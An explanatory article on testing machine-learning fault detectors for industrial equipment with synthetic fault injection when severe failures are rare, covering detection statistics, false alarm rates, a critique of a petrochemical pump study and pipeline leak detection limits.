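# Validating machine-learning fault detectors when severe faults are rare: synthetic event injection and its limits

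## Why rare severe faults are hard to test for

A fault detector is software that reads sensor data from a machine or an industrial process and raises an alert when the equipment appears faulty. Refineries, pipelines, power stations and helicopters all use such software. Much of it now relies on machine learning, in which engineers fit a statistical model to past recordings and use it to score new ones, instead of setting a limit for every sensor. The purpose is to warn of faults early. A bearing that will seize in three weeks often vibrates a little differently today, and a maintenance crew that knows this can replace it at a planned stop.

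Before a plant relies on a fault detector, someone has to show that it works. One test is to run it on recordings of past faults and measure its detection rate, the share of fault events that set off an alert. But these recordings contain almost none of the severe faults the plant wanted the detector for. Engineers therefore create fault events and add them to the data or the equipment to test the detector, which is called synthetic event injection. They change numbers in a recording, compute readings from a model of the machine, cut a notch in a gear, or deliberately let oil out of a pipeline. How well success on these events predicts detection of the next real failure depends on how the events were made and on some statistics simple enough to do by hand.

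### From sensor reading to alert

For example, *Cross-Asset Knowledge Transfer for Early Fault Detection of Data-Scarce Assets* (Wang, Li and Shi, 2026) describes a fault detector for rolling bearings that uses vibration data from a test rig. Accelerometers on the bearing housings take 20,000 readings a second on three channels. Software splits the readings into fixed-length windows, and a neural network uses each window to estimate the probability that the bearing will be in an abnormal state a set time later. The detector issues a warning when this probability reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more faults but produces more false alarms.

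The same study also uses a much simpler detector, a control chart. It takes the average vibration strength in each window, *r*, and smooths the series with the rule *z*(new) = λ*r* + (1 − λ)*z*(old), where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how fast old values fade. The alarm limit is the mean of *r* over an initial healthy period plus a multiple of its standard deviation, with a correction for the smoothing. The chart marks the start of a fault when *z* first crosses the limit. Wang and colleagues used the chart to label an old recording and checked the flagged stretches by hand because such a chart can raise false alarms.

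The control chart is an anomaly detector, which is trained only on data from normal operation and flags departures from it. The neural network is a supervised classifier, which is trained on labelled examples of both normal and faulty operation. A classifier can learn to recognise a particular fault, and to ignore a harmless oddity such as a change of load if the training examples include it. An anomaly detector flags unusual data whether or not a fault caused it, so it can in principle detect a new kind of failure, but it can also react to a harmless change such as a new brand of lubricant.

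### Why the record is nearly all normal

The review *Neuro-symbolic AI for Predictive Maintenance (PdM)* (2026) attributes the scarcity of run-to-failure data to the fact that crews typically repair equipment before catastrophic failure, so the recordings stop at the early symptoms. Parts that crews replace on a schedule leave even less fault data, and a newly installed machine has no fault history. The operating record of one petrochemical pump used to test a detector contained no severe events.

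Good practice makes examples of faults even scarcer. Shyalika, Wickramarachchi and colleagues (2024) observe in *Evaluating the Role of Data Enrichment Approaches Towards Rare Event Analysis* that failures become rarer as a manufacturing industry matures. A production line with several quality checks removes most defective items before the last check, where the new detector is often meant to go. Labelling also costs money. Inspectors can find some defects only by cutting the product open, which they do only to a small sample.

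The faults that do get recorded are a skewed sample. When existing alarms and inspections catch a fault, the record shows only its first stage. The only faults recorded all the way to failure are those that the alarms and inspections missed. Failures without precedent, such as those involving a new alloy or an unfamiliar combination of valve positions, are missing by definition. Operators could in theory pool their data, but little is publicly available. *Marine Engine Fault Dataset* (2026) cites the scarcity of real fault data from ships' machinery as the reason for running an engine under controlled fault conditions instead.

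Faults described as "rare" vary widely in frequency. Shyalika and colleagues call an event extremely rare when it makes up less than 1% of the observations, and one of their examples is the tearing of the paper sheet in a paper mill. The mill's record has 124 rows marked as sheet breaks in 30 days, or about four a day, so there is plenty of data on this nuisance fault. A burst pressure vessel or a seized gearbox might occur once in ten years at a given site, and good results on the paper mill data are not evidence that a method would detect such faults.

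### How many faulty examples a detector needs

The choice between a classifier and an anomaly detector depends largely on how many faults are available for training. Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi (2026), in *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems*, tried to quantify this dependence. They generated artificial data points with either two or ten features (numbers computed from raw sensor signals). Healthy points came from three clusters and faulty points from a spherical shell around the central cluster. Because they had set both distributions, they could calculate the performance of the best possible detector. If it wrongly flagged 1% of healthy points, it would still miss 7.4% of faulty ones with two features and 15% with ten.

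They then trained 14 detectors on sets of 1,000 to 10,000 points with varying numbers of faulty examples, and scored each by the chance that it ranks a random faulty point above a random healthy one. With 20 faulty examples or fewer, methods that used only healthy data did best at every size of training set. The best of these were simple. One measures the distance from a new point to its nearest healthy neighbours, and another compares how densely the points lie around it. Methods that used the fault labels overtook them at around 30 to 50 faulty examples. Ordinary classifiers then did best on data with two features, while hybrids that feed the output of anomaly detectors into a classifier did best on data with ten. Extra healthy data made little difference in most cases, so a plant with only three recorded faults probably can't make up for the shortage with ten years of healthy data.

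These thresholds are probably optimistic for real machinery. Each artificial point was drawn independently, whereas a real fault produces thousands of similar readings. In the bearing study, the "data-rich" bearing ran for about 17 minutes before an automatic shutdown, long enough for some 20 million readings on each channel. All of them belong to a single failure, in which six of the ten rivets in the bearing's cage broke. For a comparison with Wheat and colleagues' figure of 30 to 50, that recording counts as much closer to one example than to thousands.

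Choosing among detectors is risky with so few faults. The smallest training sets in Wheat and colleagues' study had 1,000 data points, five of them faulty. They held back a fifth of the data at a time for validation, as is usual, so each validation set had only one faulty point. They then tested the detector with the best validation score on a large fresh dataset. In the two-feature problem, its test score ranged from 1.6 percentage points better than its validation score to 47.6 points worse. With 10,000 data points and 50 faults, the range shrank to between 1.3 percentage points better and 3.7 worse. Part of the drop comes from the selection itself, because the detector with the best of 14 noisy scores tends to have benefited from chance.

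An anomaly detector can be trained without faulty examples, but testing whether it catches faults still requires them. Wang and colleagues can put an upper bound on their method's share of false alarms in the normal training data, because the method penalises false alarms directly. They have no corresponding bound for missed faults, because normal data contain no information about where that machine's faulty readings will lie.

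### Accuracy and false alarms

Accuracy, the share of readings that a detector labels correctly, is the most familiar score in machine learning, but it is nearly useless when faults are rare. The paper mill's record has 18,398 readings, and a program that never raised an alert would label 99.3% of them correctly. The problem gets worse as faults become rarer. Suppose a sensor delivers one reading a minute for ten years, about 5.26 million in all, and the only severe fault in that time is visible for one hour. A program that never alerts would have an accuracy of 99.999%, while a detector that flags every minute of the fault but is wrong on 0.1% of normal readings would score lower, at 99.9%.

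At one reading a minute, the software takes 525,600 readings a year, so a 0.1% error rate on normal readings produces about 526 false alarms a year, or ten a week. Over the decade, that makes about 5,260 false alarms and one real event, so an operator who checks the machine after an alert has roughly a one in 5,000 chance of finding the fault. At one reading a second, the same 0.1% produces more than 31,000 false alarms a year. The useful measure is therefore the false alarm rate, the number of alerts per unit of time that no real fault caused, because a percentage of readings doesn't account for how often the software takes them.

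In computer security, Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that false alarms, not missed attacks, limit what an intrusion detector can do, because real attacks make up so little of the traffic. The problem persists. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites measurements from one large security centre where about 0.01% of daily alerts were connected to a true attack. People stop responding to alarms that are so rarely real. Designers of industrial software also recognise this risk. *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) describes an assistant for maintenance staff whose language model instructions include a warning that a wrong call wastes time and loses the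 human's trust.

The simplest way to reduce false alerts is to set a stricter threshold, but this also delays the detection of real faults. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026), a study of computing stations in orbit, considers 100,000 sensor channels that software tests once a second. To limit purely random false alerts to one every ten days, the probability of a false alert in each test must be no more than about 1.2 in 100 billion. If the sensor noise follows a normal distribution, the alarm limit then has to be 6.8 standard deviations from the mean. By the same formulas, if a slow fault shifts a reading two standard deviations toward the limit, the reading crosses it about once in 1.2 million tests, or once in two weeks.

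Better designs accumulate evidence over time. If software averages 100 successive readings and their errors are independent, the noise shrinks tenfold, and the shift of two standard deviations becomes a shift of twenty. Requiring several consecutive flagged readings before sending an alert works in a similar way. But a hot afternoon or a sticking sensor disturbs hundreds of readings in a row, so their errors are not independent and averaging does not reduce them.

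Engineers can at least measure the false alarm rate without creating any faults, because it requires only baseline data (sensor recordings from ordinary operation), and plants have years of those. Some of these recordings may contain a fault that nobody noticed, though, and data from summer are a poor guide to the false alarm rate in winter. Any detection rate should come with the false alarm rate at the same threshold. Koshti, Parker and colleagues (2021), in *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration*, a NASA document on inspecting metal parts for cracks, give the extreme case of an inspector who detects 100% of the flaws by calling everything a flaw.

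### How many events a test needs

Suppose a detector has caught every fault in a test. How much that proves depends on the number of faults. If the true detection rate is *p* and the events are independent, the chance of catching all *n* of them is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, *pⁿ*. A detector that misses one fault in ten will therefore get through a test of ten events without a miss about 35% of the time. To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is above *p*, engineers need a test so long that a detector with rate *p* would pass it at most 5% of the time. Setting *pⁿ* = 0.05 and solving for *n* gives

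*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(*p*),

rounded up to the next whole number. The last two columns below convert the result into waiting time, on the assumption that each machine suffers one severe fault in ten years.

| Detection rate to show | Events needed, with no misses | Wait with one machine | Wait with 100 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 90% | 29 | 290 years | about 3 years |
| above 95% | 59 | 590 years | about 6 years |
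| above 99% | 299 | 2,990 years | about 30 years |

The figure of 29 has a long history in aerospace, where inspectors have to show that they can find cracks. AFGROW's *POD Analysis*, a chapter of a handbook on damage-tolerant design, calls the test the "29 out of 29" method. Finding 28 out of 28 falls just short, with a lower confidence limit of 89.9%. An inspector who misses one crack needs 45 detections out of 46, and one who misses two needs 59 out of 61. The handbook also describes drawbacks of the method. An inspection with a true detection rate of 97.6% has only an even chance of passing, and one with a rate of 99.5% still fails about one time in seven. A pass on cracks of one size also doesn't show how fast performance falls off for smaller ones.

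NASA often finds it hard to produce even 29 flawed specimens, so Koshti and colleagues wrote their guidebook for cases with fewer. Their method uses the strength of the signal from each flaw instead of just a hit or miss, which extracts more information from each specimen. However, it requires assumptions about how the signals spread around their average, and it only applies where a larger flaw gives a stronger signal.

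All this work yields only a modest gain in safety. Iowa State University's *Reliably Detected Flaw Size* explains that an inspection that finds nine out of ten flaws lowers the probability of a catastrophic failure about tenfold, while the target for commercial aircraft is one such failure in a billion flight hours. Design, maintenance and other safeguards have to provide the rest of the risk reduction. An operator would present these alongside the detector's results in an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

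The formula assumes that the events are independent and that they are drawn at random from the population the engineers want to make a claim about. Injected events fit neither assumption well. Twenty-nine artificial faults generated by one script and added to one week of data from one pump are closer to one event repeated 29 times than to 29 independent events. Random selection is also a problem. AFGROW's handbook states that the percentage refers to a crack randomly selected from all cracks of the given size, but when an engineer designs the events, the population is whatever the engineer's procedure can generate. A perfect score on 299 of these events supports a claim of 99% only for faults generated by that procedure. Extending the claim to real faults requires a separate argument about how closely the generated faults resemble them.

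### Four ways to make a fault

The method that takes the least effort is the overlay, in which an engineer alters the values in baseline data, for instance by adding a slow upward drift to a temperature. The noise, daily cycles and sensor quirks are real, and a computer can produce thousands of variants overnight. However, an overlay doesn't reproduce how the rest of the plant responds to a fault. When a real pump overheats, the pressure, flow and motor current also change, and a controller or an operator may step in. In an overlay, the other channels change only if the engineer alters them too. In *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, Blakely (2026) altered recorded data to imitate cyberattacks on industrial plants and kept each altered value within its channel's permitted range, but he notes that this does not show that the plant could physically reach such a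 state. Overlays also increase the risk of data leakage, in which information about the test data reaches the model in training and inflates its test score. This can easily happen when the same recording supplies the background for both the training and test data.

A simulated fault is an event whose sensor data come from a physical or computational model of the equipment. The model's equations make the sensor channels move together, and engineers can safely simulate an explosion. But the data don't reflect anything the modeller left out or did not know about, such as worn parts, badly placed sensors or odd operating habits. For years the only large dataset for machine-learning detectors in chemical plants came from one simulator, the Tennessee Eastman process, and *Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (2025) describes its data as considerably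 better behaved than those of a real process. Blakely applied the same kinds of disturbance to data from a simulated chemical process and from a real sodium-cooled test facility. The detection rates on the simulator did not carry over to the facility, though the ranking of the detectors did to some extent. The two processes also differ in kind, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of simulation, but it gives good reason not to quote a simulator's detection rate as a forecast.

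A seeded fault is real physical damage made on purpose, such as a notch cut in a bearing, so sensors record a real physical response. But the damage may not resemble what occurs naturally. A saw or an electric spark leaves a clean slot of known size, while fatigue produces a ragged crack that grows over months and sheds debris. Koshti and colleagues define natural and deliberately made flaws separately and allow for a correction that relates the signals from the two. Wheat and colleagues add that some defects are difficult to replicate, and that artificial examples may be useful for training but do not fully replace natural ones as long as the two differ in distribution. Each seeded fault also uses up a part, usually on a test rig rather than in a working plant, so experiments tend to have few of them.

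In a staged event, operators create a real disturbance in a working plant, for example by opening a valve to draw oil from a pipeline and checking whether the leak detector responds. This tests the detector with the plant's actual equipment, sensors, control system and background noise. However, the most severe faults, such as a rupture, are too dangerous to stage. Staged events are therefore small or short, and operators run them where a crew can contain them, on a day when the plant is running steadily and the staff know about the test.

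The methods become roughly more realistic from overlays to staged events, but the number of events a plant can practically produce falls. A plant can easily produce 299 overlays but will struggle to stage 29 leaks. All four methods also require an engineer to think of the fault first.

### Failure modes that nobody injected

A failure mode is one particular way in which equipment or a process fails, such as a cracked gear or a leaking seal. Detectors are usually good at some modes and poor at others, so a detector's true detection rate is an average over failure modes, with each mode weighted by its share of the real faults:

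*D* = *w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ + … + *wₖdₖ*,

where *d* is the detection rate for a mode, *w* its share, and the shares add up to 1.

Injection can measure the *d*'s, the detection rates for each fault type, but the *w*'s, each type's share of real faults, have to come from elsewhere. A plain average over the injected events instead uses the proportions the engineer chose to inject. Suppose a detector catches every worn bearing and every leaking seal but only 40% of cracked shafts. A test with equal numbers of each gives an overall detection rate of 80%. The same detector would catch 97% of the plant's real faults if 80% were worn bearings, 15% leaking seals and 5% cracked shafts, but only 64% if 20% were worn bearings, 20% leaking seals and 60% cracked shafts.

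Researchers on fault-tolerant computers worked on this problem decades ago. *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems* (Arlat, Costes and colleagues, 1993) combines the results of injection experiments with a model of how faults actually occur. *Coverage estimation methods for stratified fault-injection* (Cukier, Powell and Arlat, 1999) develops estimates based on sampling within separate classes of faults. For severe industrial faults, the weight given to each fault mode is uncertain because it has to be estimated from the same few recorded faults that made injection necessary. Engineers can at least report the detection rate for each mode separately and let others apply their own weights. Where severity matters more than frequency, the weights can reflect the expected damage from each mode instead of its share of events.

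Failure modes missing from the list are a harder problem. Engineers usually draw up the list with a failure mode and effects analysis, a part-by-part review of what could go wrong and what would follow. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *FMEA(C) limits* accepts the method's reputation for completeness when it is applied to single parts, provided that the review omits no part and the reviewers know every way each part can fail. But the method does not produce a full list of the common causes that disable several parts at once, or systematically examine combinations of failures, and severe accidents often involve such causes or combinations.

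Let *u* be the share of real faults whose mode is not on the list. The true detection rate is then

*D* = (1 − *u*) × (rate on listed modes) + *u* × (rate on unlisted modes),

and no injected event bears on the last term. Suppose a detector catches 99% of faults in the listed modes, and 30% of real faults are of unlisted kinds. If it catches none of the unlisted faults, *D* is 0.7 × 0.99, or 69%. If it catches all of them, *D* is 99%. The true rate may lie anywhere between the two. More injection does not narrow the range, because its width is simply *u*. Even raising the rate on listed modes from 99% to a perfect 100% would lift the lower end by less than one percentage point.

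The 30% is only an illustration. A plant can look for a better figure in past incident reports by counting how many faults had a mode that was missing from the analysis in use at the time. An anomaly detector should be more likely than a classifier to catch some of these unlisted faults, because it doesn't rely on a list. How many it catches can be measured only on real failures, which are few. If it detects all of three real failures, the formula for a test without misses shows with 95% confidence only that its detection rate is above 37%.

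## A petrochemical pump with injected alarm values

Some plants have fewer than three real failures to test on. In *AI-Powered Machine Learning Approaches for Fault Diagnosis in Industrial Pumps*, Alghtus, Gannan and colleagues (2025) used data from a large vertical centrifugal pump, which raises the pressure of a liquid by flinging it outward from a spinning wheel called the impeller. The pump runs at a petrochemical site in the Gulf region, and an industrial partner in Qatar supplied the data in confidence. Sensors recorded vibration, temperature, flow, pressure and motor current. No reading crossed the site engineers' fixed limits, so the data contained no severe event for training or testing a detector.

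The researchers created synthetic events with about the simplest overlay possible, replacing one sensor's values during randomly chosen time intervals with numbers roughly 15–35% above its fixed limit. Two of the three machine-learning models they trained reached about 99–100% accuracy. Those scores are very weak evidence that either model would detect a pump failure, for reasons that can be checked with the paper's numbers.

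### Labels and scores

Alghtus and colleagues sort every reading into one of three classes. A reading above the sensor's fixed limit is a Critical Alert. A reading within the limit but above the 95th percentile of the sensor's own history (the value that 95% of its readings do not exceed) is an Early Warning. Everything else is Normal. The injected ranges in the table below follow from the 15–35% rule, though the paper states only the range for pressure explicitly.

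| Sensor | 95th percentile | Real readings above it | Fixed limit | Injected values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibration (mm/s) | 1.64 | 37 | 5.0 | 5.75–6.75 |
| Temperature (°C) | 55.01 | 36 | 80 | 92–108 |
| Flow (m³/h) | 2,666.74 | 37 | 2,800 | 3,220–3,780 |
| Pressure (bar) | 4.77 | 37 | 6.0 | 6.9–8.1 |
| Current (A) | 231.89 | 35 | 240 | 276–324 |

All three models are classifiers. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, each a sequence of yes-or-no questions such as whether the pressure exceeds 5 bar. XGBoost builds its trees one at a time, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. A support vector machine separates the classes with the boundary that has the widest margin. Each model received the five sensor readings for one moment and predicted the class of a given sensor's reading. The models were trained on 75% of the data and tested on the other 25%.

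On the original data, the random forest made no mistakes and XGBoost made one, classifying a pressure warning as normal. The support vector machine had an accuracy of 97–99%, but its recall on warnings ranged from 0 to 0.67 depending on the sensor. Recall is the share of a class's readings that the model classifies correctly, similar to a detection rate but counted over readings instead of events. After the injections, the random forest still scored 99–100% and detected every injected alert, while XGBoost scored about 99%. The support vector machine's accuracy fell to 94–95%, with recall between 0 and 0.3.

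### A one-line rule that scores 100%

The pressure label is critical when the pressure reading is above 6.0, warning when it is above 4.77, and normal otherwise. The model that predicts this label receives the same reading as an input. A single line of code can apply the rule and label every reading in the dataset correctly, so the other four sensors can't improve the result. The rule would also be right for any other pump with the same limits, healthy or broken. These labels are circular because the authors computed them from the same numbers that they gave the model. A high score shows that the model has recovered two thresholds that the engineers already had.

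For critical alerts, the model does not need to recover the threshold accurately. No real pressure reading exceeded 6.0 bar and the injected ones start at about 6.9, so a cut anywhere in that gap separates them perfectly. The gap is much wider for vibration, where injected values start at 5.75 mm/s and 95% of real readings were at or below 1.64. XGBoost still misclassified some injected vibration and current alerts, so it did worse than the rule it was trained to reproduce. Warnings have no such gap. A tree places its cut between the highest normal reading and the lowest warning in the training data, and a test reading very close to the threshold can fall on the wrong side. This is probably why XGBoost missed its one pressure warning.

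*Spiking Neural Networks for Low-Power Vibration-Based Predictive Maintenance* (2025) avoids circular labels in detecting cavitation, the formation and collapse of vapour bubbles inside a pump. Each recording captures about two and a half seconds of vibration, while the cavitation label comes from the suction pressure. The researchers knew that their pump always cavitated below 0.75 bar, and an experienced operator adjusted the labels by listening to the pump with a stethoscope. A model can predict these labels from vibration only if cavitation changes the vibration.

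A further weakness of the Gulf study is that nobody knows whether anything was wrong with the pump when the warnings occurred. About 5% of any pump's readings lie above their 95th percentile, even if the pump is new. Alghtus and colleagues treat these readings as early deviations and conclude that the adaptive threshold is more sensitive than the fixed limit, but the count follows from the definition of a percentile. The five sensors produced 182 warnings in total. The pump was under at least one warning for between 5% and 25% of the record, depending on how much the warnings overlapped, and a perfect classifier would reproduce all of them. The threshold could also miss a fault that develops over months, because if a plant keeps recalculating the percentile from recent data, the fault will raise the threshold along with the readings.

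### One sensor at a time, and only upward

The authors changed one sensor at a time to keep the events physically plausible, but for most pump faults this makes them less plausible. *Mechanical Science Module 3 Pumps*, a US Department of Energy training text, explains that a centrifugal pump running at constant speed delivers more flow only when it works against less head, which is pressure expressed as a height of liquid. This pump could therefore hardly reach the injected flow of 3,500 m³/h with no change in pressure or current.

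Faults also tend to affect several measurements. R2 Reliability's *CBM Tables derived from ISO 17359* reproduces an international condition-monitoring standard's examples of which pump faults affect which of ten kinds of measurement. A damaged impeller and a damaged bearing can each change eight of them, and bearing wear and damaged seals can each change five. Only unbalance and a mounting fault are matched to a single measurement.

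A sudden jump in one channel while the others stay steady looks more like a broken sensor than a broken pump. Alghtus and colleagues removed known sensor glitches and logging errors from the data before injecting the alarm values, so they never tested whether their models could tell a glitch from a fault, which is one of the harder tasks for a detector in a working plant.

The labelling rule also has no lower limit, so any reading at or below the 95th percentile counts as normal, even zero, although several serious pump problems cause low readings. When gas fills the casing, as DOE describes, the impeller spins in a bubble and cannot push liquid through, and the packing and bearings can lose their cooling. Flow and pressure collapse, and the motor current should also fall because the impeller has little to push against. The rule labels all three readings normal. A model trained on these labels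 will learn to treat a pump that delivers nothing as healthy, and a test that uses the same labels will count the missing alert as correct. The temperature might eventually cross its limit, but the bearings could be damaged by then.

### About nine warnings per sensor

The paper doesn't state the number of readings, but it can be estimated from the warning counts. If 37 readings are the top 5%, there were about 740 in all, of which about 185 went into the test set. That leaves roughly nine warnings per sensor for testing. Two of the reported scores fit this estimate. A recall of 0.67 is six out of nine, and one XGBoost error among 5 × 185 predictions gives the 99.9% accuracy in the paper's summary table. Another figure does not fit. The support vector machine missed all nine flow warnings, which would make its accuracy about 95%, but its lowest reported accuracy on real data is 97%.

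The injected alerts were probably fewer still. After the injections, the support vector machine missed nearly all abnormal readings and was still 94–95% accurate, so about that share of the test readings must have been normal. Since warnings account for about 5%, the critical alerts can't have been much more than 1%, or around two per sensor in the test set. By the sample-size formula for tests without a miss, nine detections out of nine show with 95% confidence only that the true detection rate is above 72%, and two out of two only that it is above 22%. Even these bounds assume independent events, which neighbouring readings from one pump are not.

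Injected events also went into the training data. Alghtus and colleagues drew the training and test sets so that both had the same proportions of normal readings, warnings and critical alerts. The real data contained no critical alerts, so every one the models learned from was injected, using the same rule as in the test set. For critical alerts, the test therefore shows only whether a model can recognise more events made by that rule.

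This way of drawing the test set also ignores the order of the readings. If each reading has a 75% chance of going into the training set, about 94% of test readings have at least one immediate neighbour there. A pump's pressure usually changes little from one reading to the next, so most test readings are very similar to readings the model was trained on. Because of this data leakage, the test doesn't measure how well the model would work in next month's weather or at a different production rate. The leakage probably made little difference to the scores here, because circular labels would have produced nearly perfect results with any split.

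### Uses of a simple injection test

The injections did expose a bad model. Always predicting "normal" would have matched the support vector machine's accuracy of 94–95%, so Alghtus and colleagues were right to report recall as well. The model's poor recall on real warnings had already suggested that it seldom predicted the rare classes. The injected alerts showed that it could also miss values far above the engineering limit, which is much worse. Alghtus and colleagues conclude that support vector machines are not robust on imbalanced or noisy data, but this evidence doesn't support such a broad claim, since rescaling the inputs or giving more weight to rare classes might have fixed the model.

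Injected alarm values are also a sensible check of the path from sensor to alert. Putting a pressure of 8 bar in the data stream should reveal a unit error, a swapped column or a lost message that could stop an alarm from reaching the control room. A plant could run this check after every software update. It is like the test button on a smoke alarm, which checks the battery and the horn but not whether smoke from a fire would reach the detector. An ordinary alarm limit would also pass this test, so passing it doesn't require machine learning.

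### A better test for the same pump

Machine learning could be more useful for a fault that changes several sensor readings slightly while all of them stay below their limits. Cavitation is a good candidate. It begins when the pressure at the impeller's inlet falls so low that the liquid turns to vapour. The vapour bubbles collapse where the pressure is higher, and over hours or days the repeated shocks can destroy an impeller. According to DOE, a cavitating pump can sound like a can of marbles being shaken, and operators in a remote control room may see discharge pressure, flow and motor current fluctuate.

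In *Effect of Vibration and Noise Measuring Points Distribution on the Sensitivity*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2022) measured how these signals change as cavitation develops. They ran a small centrifugal pump with the outlet valve fixed and gradually lowered the inlet pressure with a vacuum pump. The motor current fell by about 2%, recovered somewhat and then declined again. By the time cavitation was fully developed by the conventional engineering standard, the head had fallen by 3% and the flow by about 2.8%. The vibration level at the inlet flange, measured in decibels, had risen by about 0.6%, which at 130 decibels would be an increase of about 9% in amplitude. The current dropped sharply, by about 12%, only when cavitation became severe.

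The next table shows how changes of this size would affect invented but ordinary readings for the Gulf pump, assuming pressure falls in proportion to head.

| Sensor | Before | With cavitation | 95th percentile | Label in the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow (m³/h) | 2,600 | 2,527 | 2,667 | Normal |
| Pressure (bar) | 4.60 | 4.46 | 4.77 | Normal |
| Current (A) | 228 | 223 | 232 | Normal |
| Vibration (mm/s) | 1.30 | 1.42 | 1.64 | Normal |

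The readings look suspicious only in combination. When an operator partly closes the discharge valve, flow falls and pressure rises, but in Zhou and colleagues' test both fell. A drop in motor speed also lowers both, so the detector needs speed as an input unless the pump runs at constant speed. According to the US Electric Power Research Institute's *Vertical Pump Maintenance Guide* (2012), flow changes in proportion to speed, and head in proportion to the square of speed.

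Engineers could build the test by overlaying these joint changes on the pump's baseline data, varying the start date, speed of development and severity. They should add the fluctuations that DOE describes as well as the shifts in level, if the plant records data often enough to show them. The labels would come from the injection schedule, which records when each fault began, rather than from a threshold on the readings. The test should also include harmless events, such as a valve adjustment, a change in speed and a single sensor that sticks or jumps, to check whether the detector can distinguish pump faults from other changes.

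Bearing wear would be a second, slower test, with vibration and temperature rising over weeks. EPRI lists increased bearing clearance as a cause of high vibration, and a loose bearing typically vibrates at one, two and three times the shaft's running speed. The Gulf data give vibration as a single figure, which does not show this pattern. One company standard that EPRI reproduces limits overall vibration to 5.13 mm/s, close to the Gulf site's 5.0, but limits vibration at any one frequency between 1.1 and 10 times running speed to 2.56 mm/s. A worn bearing could exceed the lower limit while overall vibration stayed acceptable.

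*Survey of pump and pump unit vibration* (2023), from the Swedish energy research organisation Energiforsk, notes that sensors are harder to attach at different points on a vertical pump than on a horizontal one. It recommends calculating how the whole machine vibrates, partly to estimate the motion of hidden parts. An overlay of bearing wear should therefore allow for a weak signal at the sensor. Temperature may sometimes give an earlier sign than vibration. The trade magazine Pumps & Systems describes a maintenance team that replaced a pump because its temperature was rising. The team never established the cause, and might have missed the problem if it had relied on vibration alone.

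For a fair test, engineers should train the models and calculate every threshold using only the earlier part of the record, then test on the later part. They should leave injected events out of an anomaly detector's training data. They could train a classifier on cavitation and test it on bearing wear to get some idea of how it handles an unfamiliar fault. They should report the share of events detected, the false alarm rate at the same setting and how much earlier the model raised an alarm than a fixed limit would have. They should also test the one-line rule and a control chart in the same way, since a complicated model isn't worth installing if it cannot beat them.

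This would still be a test on overlays, and its value would depend on how well the added changes match the real pump. Zhou and colleagues' pump was designed for 5 m³/h, whereas the Gulf pump's flow limit is 2,800, and they caution that fault thresholds differ between types of pump. If the plant automatically opens a valve to hold the flow steady, cavitation won't reduce the flow as it did in their test, and the overlay has to show the valve moving instead. Manufacturers test how much inlet pressure their pumps need to avoid cavitation, so the plant may be able to get better data on the pump itself by asking for recordings of vibration, pressure, flow and current from those tests.

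## Oil pipelines: staged leaks and actual spills

An oil company can stage a real leak by drawing oil out of a working pipeline. US operators must also report their spills to the federal regulator, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), so staged tests can be compared with a record of real failures, which the Gulf pump did not have. In *Leak Detection Study*, Shaw, Phillips and colleagues (2012) compiled the spill reports from January 2010 to early July 2012 for the regulator. Along pipeline routes, leak-detection software had helped to detect only 17 of the 86 releases that happened while it was working. A system can pass every staged test and still perform this poorly on real spills, because the tests leave out much of what goes wrong in the field.

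### Comparing what goes in with what comes out

The software is called computational pipeline monitoring, or CPM. It uses readings from SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), the system through which controllers watch and run the line. SCADA also has simpler alarms of its own, for example for low pressure. The basic form of CPM calculates

leak = volume in − volume out − increase in the volume stored in the line,

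and issues an alarm when the result exceeds a limit.

The last term matters because the volume of oil changes with temperature and pressure. In one of Shaw and colleagues' cases, 1,709 feet of 12-inch pipe held 10,214 gallons, or about six gallons a foot. At that rate, 100 miles of pipe hold about 75,000 barrels of 42 gallons each. A temperature change of one degree Celsius would change that volume by roughly 0.1%, or 75 barrels. If the line carries 20,000 barrels a day, 833 barrels enter in an hour, so omitting the correction could produce an apparent loss of 9% of that hour's oil.

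More elaborate CPM systems use the laws of fluid motion to calculate flow and pressure along the whole line, then compare the results with instrument readings. Others apply statistical tests to the imbalance or look for the pressure wave that a sudden break sends along the pipe. Operators can also install sensors outside the pipe, such as cables that react to oil, but most prefer methods that use the instruments they already have.

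Those instruments limit what the software can find. If the flow measurement is uncertain by 1%, the uncertainty on a line carrying 20,000 barrels a day is 200 barrels (8,400 gallons) a day. A steady leak of 150 barrels a day stays within that margin however long it lasts. If the line has a meter at each end, with independent errors of 1%, the uncertainty of the difference between their readings is √2 times as large, or about 283 barrels a day.

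API 1149, an American Petroleum Institute standard, sets out how to calculate the smallest detectable leak for a given line. Shaw and colleagues summarise the limit as the steady uncertainty plus the uncertainty from changing conditions. If the meters contribute 200 barrels a day of uncertainty and the stored volume remains uncertain by 25 barrels after correction, the smallest detectable leak is 200 + 25/*T* barrels a day, where *T* is the number of days over which the software compares the volumes.

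| Period compared | Smallest detectable leak (barrels a day) | Oil lost in that period (barrels) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 800 | 33 |
| 1 day | 225 | 225 |
| 1 week | 204 | 1,425 |

A longer comparison finds smaller leaks, but the limit never falls below 200 barrels a day, and more oil escapes in the meantime.

In joint comments on a draft of the study, the industry groups API and the Association of Oil Pipe Lines (API/AOPL (2012)) rejected the statement that meters reliably better than about 1% are difficult to find. They wrote that even a bad meter is accurate to within 0.5%, and that the meters companies use for billing can reach 0.25%. At 0.25%, the limit in the example falls to 50 barrels a day. They also pointed out that statistical methods depend more on a meter's repeatability than on its accuracy. If a meter always reads 1% high, software can learn the error and subtract it.

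That point is fair and applies equally to machine learning. But software that keeps relearning the normal imbalance can also learn to treat a slowly growing leak as normal, just as a recalculated percentile could hide a slow fault in the Gulf pump. The study's contractors kept their statement about the limit because they thought the text already included enough caveats, according to PHMSA's *Summary of Comments to Leak Detection Draft Report and Contractor Responses*.

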